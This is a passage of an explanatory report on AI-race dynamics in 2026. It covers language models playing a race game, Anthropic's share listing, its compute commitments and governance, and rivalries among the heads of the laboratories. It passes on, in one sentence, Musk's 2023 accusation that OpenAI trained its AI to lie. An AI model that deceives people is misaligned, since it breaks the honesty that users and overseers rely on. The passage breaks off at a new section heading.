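In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (August 2026) had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the same race game. In the main comparison with people, seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played against copies of itself. The researchers also trained a statistical program to predict each player's next move and measured which information most improved its predictions.

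| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Most useful information for predicting the next move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stood out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move |
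| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano and people had almost the same average, but for different reasons. Information about the rival's last move made up 48% of the program's predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. One model's average is therefore a poor guide to how people or other models would play.

Human play also varied much more than Claude Opus 5's. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play, and human players produced all of them. Every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of these patterns, both beginning with a safe move by each side.

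Claude Opus 5 nearly always played unsafe at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. Its overall average of 33% unsafe play suggests that it also played safe at 60%. These choices earn two players the most together at each level of risk. But the model's opponent was a copy of itself and tended to make the same moves, so the results do not show that it would play safe against a rival that chose to race.

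Changing the description of a company's executive in the model's instructions from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised the share of unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, appetite for risk, as measured by a gamble, had almost no relation to unsafe play. This difference is not surprising, since the description was in effect an order to the model, while the gamble only measured a person's existing preference.

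Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, also found that the results depend on the prompt and the model. In their games, language models tended to cooperate rather than settle on the Nash equilibrium when the prompt covered several rounds and both sides could gain.

A model can also make sensible-looking moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. When the researchers showed it the immediate consequences of each move, its unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, so some of its earlier caution may have come from poor arithmetic.

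### Races with three, four and five models

Pham and colleagues ran larger races only with the two OpenAI models, again with each playing copies of itself. The share of unsafe moves did not rise steadily with the number of players:

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Position mattered more for GPT-5-nano than for GPT-5.4-nano. Without a description of the executive, GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 20% of its moves when it was leading or tied for the lead and in 33% when it was last, compared with 84% and 87% for GPT-5.4-nano. When the researchers described GPT-5-nano's executive as very willing to take risks, the model played unsafe more often when it was leading than when it was last. As with the human players, unsafe moves may have put it in the lead to begin with.

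These races cannot isolate the effect of adding a rival, because the payoffs changed too. The total income shared in each round stayed at 4, so when everyone played safe, each player earned 1 per round with two players but lost 0.2 per round with five. The prompts also grew longer, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk. Han and colleagues predicted that unsafe play is harder to displace when there are more players. That prediction still needs to be tested with people, in races where the reward for safety stays the same as the number of players grows.

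## Investors, spending commitments and the cost of delay

Unlike the participants in the race experiments, who owed nobody money, frontier developers have obligations to suppliers, lenders and shareholders. A company that would rather hold back may race because it has promised them growth. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus of October 2026 gave the clearest view yet of such promises, so most of the detailed evidence concerns that company.

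### Bills that come due anyway

Developers reserve chips and data centres years before they know what their models will earn. By autumn 2026 Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than the $68 billion the company would take in over a year at its third-quarter pace. A narrower count, which covers agreements since late 2025 and excludes cancellable and planned contracts, comes to at least $417 billion, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

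Anthropic owes much of this even if it doesn't use the chips, but most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The company told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Earlier in the year, Amodei had said that a developer could go bankrupt if it planned for tenfold annual growth and got only fivefold, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

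Anthropic has promised Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 and Musk's SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion by 2029, and both companies are its rivals. The SpaceXAI payments reach about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If Anthropic delayed its next model for six months, it would still pay SpaceXAI almost $19 billion, which SpaceXAI could spend on its own models.

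Fixed bills change a firm's decision about whether to race only if it might be unable to pay them. In the two-firm prisoner's dilemma, a firm whose rival held back got 64 from racing and 50 from holding back. If it also owed 10 either way, it would get 54 or 40, and the gap would still be 14.

Suppose a firm is sure to earn 25 if it holds back. If it races, it has a 40% chance of earning 60 and otherwise earns nothing, for an average of 24. With no debts, it does slightly better by holding back. But if it owes 30, holding back leaves its owners with nothing, because all 25 goes to the lenders. Racing gives the owners a 40% chance of keeping 30, worth 12 on average, so they prefer to race.

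The lenders would prefer the certain 25, but they cannot always make the firm act carefully. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements. That risk is the same whether a company slows down on purpose or loses its customers.

### A price that depends on growth

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in November. That price valued the company, including shares promised to staff and others, at about $1.5 trillion, or about 22 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so investors were paying almost entirely for profits they expected later.

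Such a price is sensitive to small changes in expected growth. A textbook formula values a company at next year's profit divided by *r* − *g*, where *r* is the annual return investors require and *g* is the rate at which they expect profits to grow forever. If *r* is 10% and *g* is 8%, the company is worth 50 times next year's profit. If *g* drops to 7%, it is worth 33 times that profit, a third less.

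Estimates of Anthropic's valuation fell from the $2 trillion investors had discussed to about $1.5 trillion after its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a run of models that customers liked less than OpenAI's. A deliberate delay might look much the same to investors, since they would see slower growth and a rival with a better model.

AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for restraint in September. Martin considers the market's reaction a strong incentive against slowing down, even for companies that believe they should. He adds that spending on AI could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, so a slowdown by a few companies might affect the whole economy.

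### Raising money on a fixed date

A lead is worth more to a company on the day it sells shares. Anthropic issued about 956 million new shares in November, so each extra dollar on the share price brought in nearly $1 billion. The company received about $79 billion, but would have received $67 billion at $70 a share, the bottom of the range it first announced. If a rival had released a much better model that week, Anthropic could have lost billions of dollars, and catching up in January would not have recovered them.

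Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which relays a Reuters report. Rivals therefore have little reason to expect the company to pause for long.

Yet the listing is also some evidence that investors don't punish every delay. The prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and investors still paid more than $78, the top of the announced range. The shares closed on the first day at just over $97, Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The delay may have been too short to worry investors.

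After a company sells its shares, it no longer faces the pressure of the sale date, but shareholders judge it every trading day. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and fell 13% between the first trade and the close.

### Staff who own shares

AI companies pay many of their employees partly in shares or *options*, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Options make employees even more sensitive to the share price than shareholders are. Suppose a researcher has options to buy shares at $60 when they trade at $83, for a profit of $23 per share. If a delay lowers the share price by 15%, to about $70.50, that profit falls by more than half, to about $10.50.

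Non-founders could sell up to 10% of their Anthropic holdings on the first day of trading, but most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Much of the staff's wealth therefore depends on the share price in May 2027, and a long delay over the winter could lower that price.

Employees usually earn their shares and options gradually, a process called *vesting*, and lose the unvested part if they leave. This helps a company that slows development keep its researchers, but it also means that employees who resign in protest can lose money. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September before his options vested and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. A colleague who shared his fears but needed the money more might have stayed and said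 nothing.

A faster rival can offer researchers more chips, work on a newer model, and shares to replace the unvested ones they would lose by leaving. The researchers most tempted are probably those who care most about capability, so a company that paused could lose them and keep its more cautious staff. That might make the company safer, but it would also help the rival pull ahead. Some researchers would move the other way, like the recruits Amodei described.

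Safety work also competes with model development for researchers and computing power inside each company. In one sample week in July, Anthropic gave safety work 6% of its computing power for AI research and development, close to the 5% Gan assumed in his model.

### What a six-month delay would cost Anthropic

Anthropic has published enough figures for a rough estimate. Its run rate at the end of October was $81 billion, or $6.75 billion a month. Suppose that it then released no new models for six months, and make the following assumptions:

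1. Without the delay, revenue would have grown by 5% a month. It grew by about 14% a month in the third quarter, but the company expects growth to slow.
2. If Anthropic delays alone, customers switch to newer models elsewhere and its revenue falls by 5% a month. If every developer delays, its revenue stays level.
3. Costs do not fall, because Anthropic has already promised to pay for most of its computing power.
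4. After the delay, Anthropic closes the gap in monthly revenue evenly over another six months.

| | Monthly revenue at the end of the delay | Revenue lost during the delay | Revenue lost during the recovery | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | $9.0 billion | – | – | – |
| Every developer delays | $6.8 billion | $7.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Anthropic delays alone | $5.0 billion | $14.2 billion | $10.2 billion | $24.4 billion |

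The second assumption is the least certain, because no frontier developer has chosen to stay behind for that long. The first also matters a great deal. If revenue would otherwise have grown by 10% a month, the delay would cost a developer about $41 billion if it acted alone and $30 billion if everyone took part.

The estimate leaves out the roughly $35 billion in commitments that fall due over six months, because Anthropic owes that money with or without a delay. Anthropic could also afford the delay. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and then raised $79 billion from the listing and $26 billion from AMD, Nvidia and other companies in a private sale. The total of about $237 billion would cover its operating costs at the third-quarter level for more than three years without any revenue. But its later commitments are much larger, so it could not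 repeat the delay indefinitely.

Shareholders could lose far more than the missing revenue. If they require a return of 10% a year, a shared delay that makes every future profit arrive six months late lowers Anthropic's value by almost 5%, or about $70 billion. If Anthropic delays alone and also has a one in five chance of permanently losing half of its future profits, its value falls by 14%, or $213 billion. Both figures already include the effect of the lost revenue, so adding it to them would count it twice.

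Whatever the exact numbers, Anthropic can afford a six-month delay but has strong reasons to want other developers to delay too. In this example, delaying alone costs its shareholders three times as much as delaying with everyone else.

### Developers with another business

A company with other income can survive a delay more easily. The figures in the table come mainly from The Tech Portal, Hindustan Times and Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*. The Meta figure, from a Bloomberg report, is the amount the company was seeking to raise, which it may not have raised.

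| Developer | Other income | Fundraising in 2026 | Stock-market listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Almost none | $107 billion in November | November 2026, at about $1.5 trillion |
| OpenAI | Little | $122 billion in March | Planned for 2027 |
| xAI | SpaceX's rockets and satellites | $86 billion in June, by SpaceX | June 2026, at $1.77 trillion, as part of SpaceX |
| Google | Advertising and cloud computing | Seeking money for data centres | Already listed |
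| Meta | Advertising | Seeking up to $95 billion | Already listed |

OpenAI raised money in March at an $840 billion valuation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*, which gives a lower figure, $110 billion, for the sum raised.

Google could still pay its bills from advertising if a delay cost it $24 billion in revenue, so it has what Askell and colleagues call lower exposure. Unlike a company close to bankruptcy, it can also give weight to the next generation of models. Google and Meta should therefore be easier to keep in an agreement.

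But a company with enough money to wait also has enough to race. Google does not need new investors to approve its next model, and it could keep spending long after a smaller rival had run short of money. Even the largest companies were looking for outside money in late 2026, however, so they were still subject to investors' expectations to some degree.

The companies also have stakes in one another. Amazon and Google each owned more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offer price. If Google owned a tenth of Anthropic, it would recover $1 of every $10 in profits it lost to Anthropic. This makes losing to Anthropic slightly less costly for Google, though probably not by enough to change its plans.

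A shared slowdown would hurt Google as more than a shareholder in Anthropic, because Google also supplies Anthropic with computing power and resells its models. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected. Share prices would fall, borrowers would struggle to repay, and revenue that companies had promised one another would never arrive. An agreement to cap computing power might cause some of the same losses for companies that sell it.

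### Shareholders without the final vote

The directors of an ordinary company can delay a product if they think this will benefit shareholders in the long run. The directors of a *public benefit corporation*, such as Anthropic, have more freedom. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They could defend a costly delay on those grounds, but the duty does not require one, because they could also defend a fast release by arguing that the model's benefits outweigh its risks.

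Two further arrangements protect Anthropic's leaders from shareholders. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a majority of them decides how to use it. Four founders can therefore outvote everyone who bought shares in November. Investors also cannot force a takeover, even if they all want one, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*.

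The other protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. It can elect and remove four of the seven directors, so it can indirectly stop a reckless release or keep directors who have angered investors. It does not run the company day to day. thezvi thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety, and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Those employees vote roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so a higher share price would let them give more away.

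The founders also have money at stake. Amodei holds about 245 million shares, worth $20 billion at the offer price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The 14% fall in the example would cost him nearly $3 billion. Control protects him from dismissal by shareholders, but not from that loss, the suppliers' bills or the departure of his staff.

A nonprofit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI, a public benefit corporation, and could replace directors who put profit before safety. The closest thing to a test of this arrangement came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not run the company without its employees. Most of them threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

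No comparable dispute has tested Anthropic's Trust. It is unclear whether the trustees would support directors who held back a model for a year while the share price halved, or whether the founders and employees would let them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the company's public-benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. The price in November showed little sign of such a discount, perhaps because investors did not expect the directors to use their freedom much.

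### Investors with a reason to wait

Investors would also lose from a disaster. Suppose Anthropic's owners see a 10% chance of a disaster that would make their shares worthless. In the example, a shared six-month delay lowers the company's value by almost 5% if no disaster occurs. The delay would still benefit the owners if it cut the chance of disaster to less than 5.6%. A delay by Anthropic alone would not be worthwhile even if it removed the danger, because it would lower the company's value by 14% to avoid a 10% risk.

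This calculation counts only their Anthropic shares. Investors who own several AI companies, or who fear for their lives and their other savings, have more reason to support a delay. But some of the harm would fall on people who own no shares, and possibly no one could compensate them. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

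Company leaders say they will accept the cost. Altman wrote in September that safety work has "significant costs" and that pacing would be "well worth this cost", according to The Times of Israel. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and not to bend to business pressure. He added that the new money made this easier to do. That is plausible, given how long Anthropic could now survive without revenue. But thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not pace its development alone, apart from letting evaluators in.

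OpenAI went beyond promises and took action when it postponed its own listing. Altman said in September that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to sell shares, because the company had to work on safety and on cooperation with governments and the rest of the industry. By staying private, OpenAI had no daily share price to defend and didn't have to impress investors on a fixed date while it did that work.

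Safety was probably not the only reason OpenAI postponed its listing. In June, when SpaceX's shares had dropped sharply, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was considering waiting until 2027, according to Business Today's *2026 public debut*. In August, a month before Altman gave his explanation, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that the company would be public in 2027. She also said that the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility. The postponement shows that a developer with plenty of cash can put off a listing, but OpenAI gave up much less by doing so than it would by holding back its models for six months. Friar left open an earlier listing if the business grew fast enough, which gave the company a reason to keep growing while it waited.

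## Distrust and founding rivalries among the heads of the laboratories

Investors, suppliers and the rewards of being first would push almost anyone running a frontier developer towards racing. The people now in charge also have a long history with one another. Of the four leading developers that Martin lists, OpenAI was founded in response to Google, and Anthropic and xAI were founded in response to OpenAI. That history makes their promises harder to believe, though it probably explains less of the race than the incentives do.

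### Someone other than Google

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, Hassabis's laboratory, the year before. Tech Emails, a website that collects executives' correspondence, lists the message among the exhibits in Musk's later lawsuit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines the exhibits with emails that OpenAI published.

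Altman wanted a foundation to own the technology. Five people, including himself and Musk, would decide how to use it when the right course was not obvious. He also planned to require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity.

On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI announced its existence, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to his recruits, and he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A few days earlier he had advised his colleagues that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. This advice is sensible for one company, but if two rivals follow it, each speeds up to match progress the other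 has not made.

The emails are good evidence of what OpenAI's founders feared, but not of what Hassabis intended. Parties to a lawsuit also tend to publish the messages that help their case.

### Musk leaves, then sues

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they needed a for-profit company to pay for computers, but could not agree on who should control it. According to Brockman, Musk insisted on 50% to 60% of the shares. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew.

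On 20 September Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk in an email that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, so they thought it a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. In the same email they told Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgement fully because they didn't understand what he was really after. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman then told one of Musk's advisers that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, less than two years after the founders had joined forces against Google.

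Musk left OpenAI in early 2018, after warning that it was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". In 2023 he accused OpenAI of training its AI to lie, and launched xAI as an alternative.

Musk sued the following year, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had taken a charity and used it to enrich themselves. Fortune (2024) reported that he also wanted OpenAI to resume publishing all its research. According to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had agreed in 2018 that the laboratory would need a for-profit arm with major investors. After the trial, they called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

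On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal.

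The rest of the case continued. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary written after 10 August, reports that Musk had not yet appealed because the court had not issued the separate final judgment he had requested. He and xAI still claimed that OpenAI and Microsoft had restricted competition, for instance by limiting OpenAI investors' freedom to back its rivals. The judge doubted this, given the "fierce competition" in AI. OpenAI had countersued for unfair competition, and the court had appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

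Musk's companies brought other cases too. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had induced an engineer to steal xAI's trade secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reported in September that Apple had settled a third suit, against Apple and OpenAI, and that the judge had refused to let OpenAI see the terms.

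Lawsuits like these make an agreement harder to negotiate because they can expose private writing, which gives rivals reason to write very little to each other. The trial made public Brockman's work journals, as well as text messages in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta appeared to plot against OpenAI.

### The group that became Anthropic

The fullest account of Anthropic's origins is a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. It relies on interviews with current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI and people close to the companies' leaders, most of whom had a side in the quarrel. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 over safety concerns, but also after years of fighting over power and credit.

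One of the early quarrels was about coordination. In the autumn of 2017, a policy adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies coordinate with one another, and eventually with the US government. Brockman thought OpenAI could use this to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei thought selling AGI to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered resigning.

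After Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman agreed. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Altman might have seen no conflict, since being able to fire a boss is not the same as running the company, but Amodei thought the second promise contradicted the first.

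In 2020 Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and named another executive as his source. The Amodeis called the executive into the room, and she said she knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having said so. When Altman later asked Amodei to stay, Amodei demanded to report directly to the board and refused to work with Brockman. In a final memo, Amodei distinguished companies that do good by selling products from companies that research AI's dangers and opportunities for the public, and wrote that the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. He, his sister and nearly a dozen others left within weeks.

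Four people told Reuters that in late 2022 Altman heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told his staff to rush out a competing product, and that OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later (ARY News, *OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). If they are right, Anthropic helped start the AI boom, even though its founders were cautious people who had left OpenAI out of distrust.

### The board's five days

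The next break occurred within OpenAI's board. When the directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, one of the four who voted to remove him, later said that he had withheld information and misinformed the board about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched.

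The board that took over after Altman's return gave a different account, based on an outside law firm's review. The firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, but that his conduct did not require his removal. It also concluded that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. In both accounts the directors no longer trusted Altman, but the accounts differ on whether they had good reason.

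Sutskever had voted for the dismissal, six years after he told Altman that he couldn't fully trust his judgement. He then changed his mind and signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return. Press reports at the time said that the old board had asked Amodei to run OpenAI and merge it with Anthropic, which might have left one fewer competitor, but he declined. The crisis ended up adding two rival laboratories. Sutskever left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, who had briefly replaced Altman, also left that year and went on to start Thinking Machines with other former OpenAI staff.

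### Insults in public

In February 2025 Musk led an investor group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and Altman mockingly offered to buy Twitter for a tenth of that. A year later, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that made fun of chatbots with adverts, just as OpenAI was introducing adverts to its own. Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest". Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman shared a colleague's post contrasting OpenAI's optimism with Anthropic's negativity. At a summit in New Delhi that month, the Indian prime minister had the technology leaders join hands for a photograph, but Altman and Amodei touched elbows instead.

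The worst quarrel concerned the US military. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in response. OpenAI then announced its own Pentagon contract. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Amodei, in a leaked message to his staff, called OpenAI's explanation "mendacious" and "safety theater" and described many of Altman's comments as "straight up lies". He had also told colleagues that the legal fight between Altman and Musk was like the one between Hitler and Stalin.

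Others have doubted Altman's sincerity. A columnist at Fortune (2026) thought that a long New Yorker profile of him, published in April, raised the question of whether his talk of safety was a pose to attract money and researchers and keep regulators away. This is one journalist's reading of another publication's article, but a rival who believes the talk was a pose will discount anything Altman promises about safety.

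Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the more openly confrontational of the two, even when they are not far apart intellectually or commercially. Some of the hostility may therefore be marketing. Anthropic's staff call its strategy the "healthy alternative", which works better if customers think its competitors are unhealthy.

### What distrust does to the decision

A chief executive who remembers broken promises is unlikely to have the 87% confidence in a rival required in one of the earlier examples, and will also interpret new evidence more harshly. Suppose a rival's new model is suspiciously good and, as in the earlier false-alarm example, such evidence appears 70% of the time if the rival has cheated and 10% of the time if it has not. An executive who had put the chance of cheating at 5% should now put it at 27%, while one who had put it at 30% should now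 put it at 75%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the second is much more likely to retaliate.

OpenAI says its agreement with the Pentagon expressly rules out mass domestic surveillance, fully autonomous weapons and automated high-stakes decisions, limits similar to those Anthropic wanted. Yet Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, publicly asked whether the deal was principled or an "opportunistic move", according to Vesti.bg's *Президентът на Anthropic атакува OpenAI заради сделка с Пентагона*. Outsiders can't easily tell which it was, because OpenAI took business that Anthropic had lost while claiming to have kept similar limits.

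OpenAI and Anthropic disagree on how to measure revenue. Anthropic counts everything customers pay, including the part it passes on to Amazon and Google, while OpenAI subtracts Microsoft's share first. Anthropic says it follows established accounting practice, but OpenAI's revenue chief told employees in April that the company considered Anthropic's figures inflated. Companies that distrust each other would probably also fight over terms like "safety research" and "adequate safeguards", which people have had far less time to define than revenue.

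Distrust can also change the payoffs by making defeat seem worse. In an earlier example, winning was worth 100, losing the race 0 and a disaster −100, and the chance of disaster was 0.2 if one firm raced and 0.3 if both did. Now suppose that each chief executive considers the rival's victory half as bad as a disaster, so that losing counts as −50:

| Value of losing to the rival | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
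|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 50 | 5 | −4 | Assurance game |
| −50 | 36 | 25 | −12.5 | −36 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Mutual restraint loses half its value because the rival still has an even chance of winning. If the value of losing is below about −18, this assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A worse loss never had this effect in the August 2026 essay, because restraint there meant that nobody built the technology. Pacing only slows the race, so it doesn't reassure someone whose main fear is that the wrong person will win.

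The founders expressed this fear in 2015 and 2017, and each time their solution was to give control of the technology to people they trusted, usually themselves. But each new laboratory also adds a competitor, which in Gan's model raises the chance of disaster. Brockman argued the opposite in 2016, telling a magazine that many AI agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. That may be right about the abuse of power, which Gan's model leaves out, but it does not help with an accident that any one of the agents could cause.

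A founder could accept all this and still start a company. If Anthropic's founders were right that OpenAI was careless, a careful rival might have done more good through its example and research than harm by adding competition. But founders judge for themselves whether they are careful, and all of them have concluded that they are.

### Agreement among enemies

Personal hostility does not seem to be the main obstacle to agreement, because the heads of the laboratories agreed on several matters in 2026. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published proposals for regulation within five weeks in the summer, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found them remarkably similar. Musk had once feared Hassabis more than anyone, but CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that he and Altman both endorsed Hassabis's idea for a standards body. In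 September Amodei's rivals endorsed his call for pacing on the day he published it, six months after his message about Altman's lies.

There is little sign that the men had come to like one another in the meantime, but the evidence of danger had grown, above all with the attack on Hugging Face and the speed at which AI was improving AI research. This suggests that common fears can outweigh personal dislike, at least on questions about what the industry as a whole should do.

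But an endorsement does not require much trust. Altman could agree with Amodei in public without relying on him for anything, and each can take the one step both promised, admitting outside evaluators, without the other. Distrust matters more when a company has to give up months of progress, trusting that a rival will do the same.

Altman described that problem on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Asked whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing", and he complained of a race "in the fog of war", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. He was describing a lack of information, which is easier to fix than dishonesty. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it was bringing in outside researchers, including a team from METR, which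 already had people inside Anthropic. If Altman and Amodei both trust METR, Amodei can rely on its findings instead of Altman's word.

The laboratories also do business with people they distrust when a contract protects them. Anthropic buys computing power from Musk's company, SpaceXAI, which can sue if Anthropic doesn't pay, but no court would enforce a promise to slow down in the same way.

Shared careers create some trust as well, because someone who knows the engineers at a rival company can judge whether its story about a strange result is plausible. Jan Leike led safety research at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic. John Schulman helped found OpenAI, worked at Anthropic and then helped start Thinking Machines. He signed the July letter and commented that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. OpenAI and Anthropic have also at times tested the safety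 of each other's models, according to Goldman.

But familiarity doesn't always help. Amodei's low opinion of Altman comes from years of working with him, and in the leaked message he cited "a pattern of behavior" he had seen often. More contact between the two might only remind Amodei of it. Their researchers have fewer old grievances, so they may find it easier to build trust.

### Would other leaders act differently?

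New leaders could make little difference in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is the better choice even for someone who trusts the rival completely. They could make a large difference in an assurance game, but only if the other companies noticed the change and believed in it. The race experiment offers a little evidence that temperament matters less than one might expect, since the human players' general appetite for risk had no detectable effect on how often they chose the unsafe move.

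Anthropic is a better test, because its founders left OpenAI to run a company differently. It now competes with OpenAI for the same customers, raises money from the same kinds of investors and went public at a higher valuation than OpenAI's last private one. In the sample week in July, 6% of its research computing went to safety. That is not the same measure as the 75% for public good in Amodei's memo, but it is hard to believe he had a company like this in mind when he wrote it, and competition seems to have changed his plans more than his views.

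Leaders can still choose differently when the losses are bearable. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, while OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon. The two companies had similar technology and wanted similar customers, so the difference must have come partly from their leaders. However, government contracts were a small part of Anthropic's business, and holding back a frontier model for a year would put nearly all of that business at risk.

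OpenAI's old board came closest to trying a different kind of leader. Two days after it dismissed Altman, it appointed Emmett Shear, who had written that September that if AI was developing at a speed of 10, it should slow to 1 or 2. Almost all employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Shear was gone within days, before he could slow anything down. Had he tried, his staff could have continued at full speed at Microsoft.

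## Contracts, shared gains and competition law

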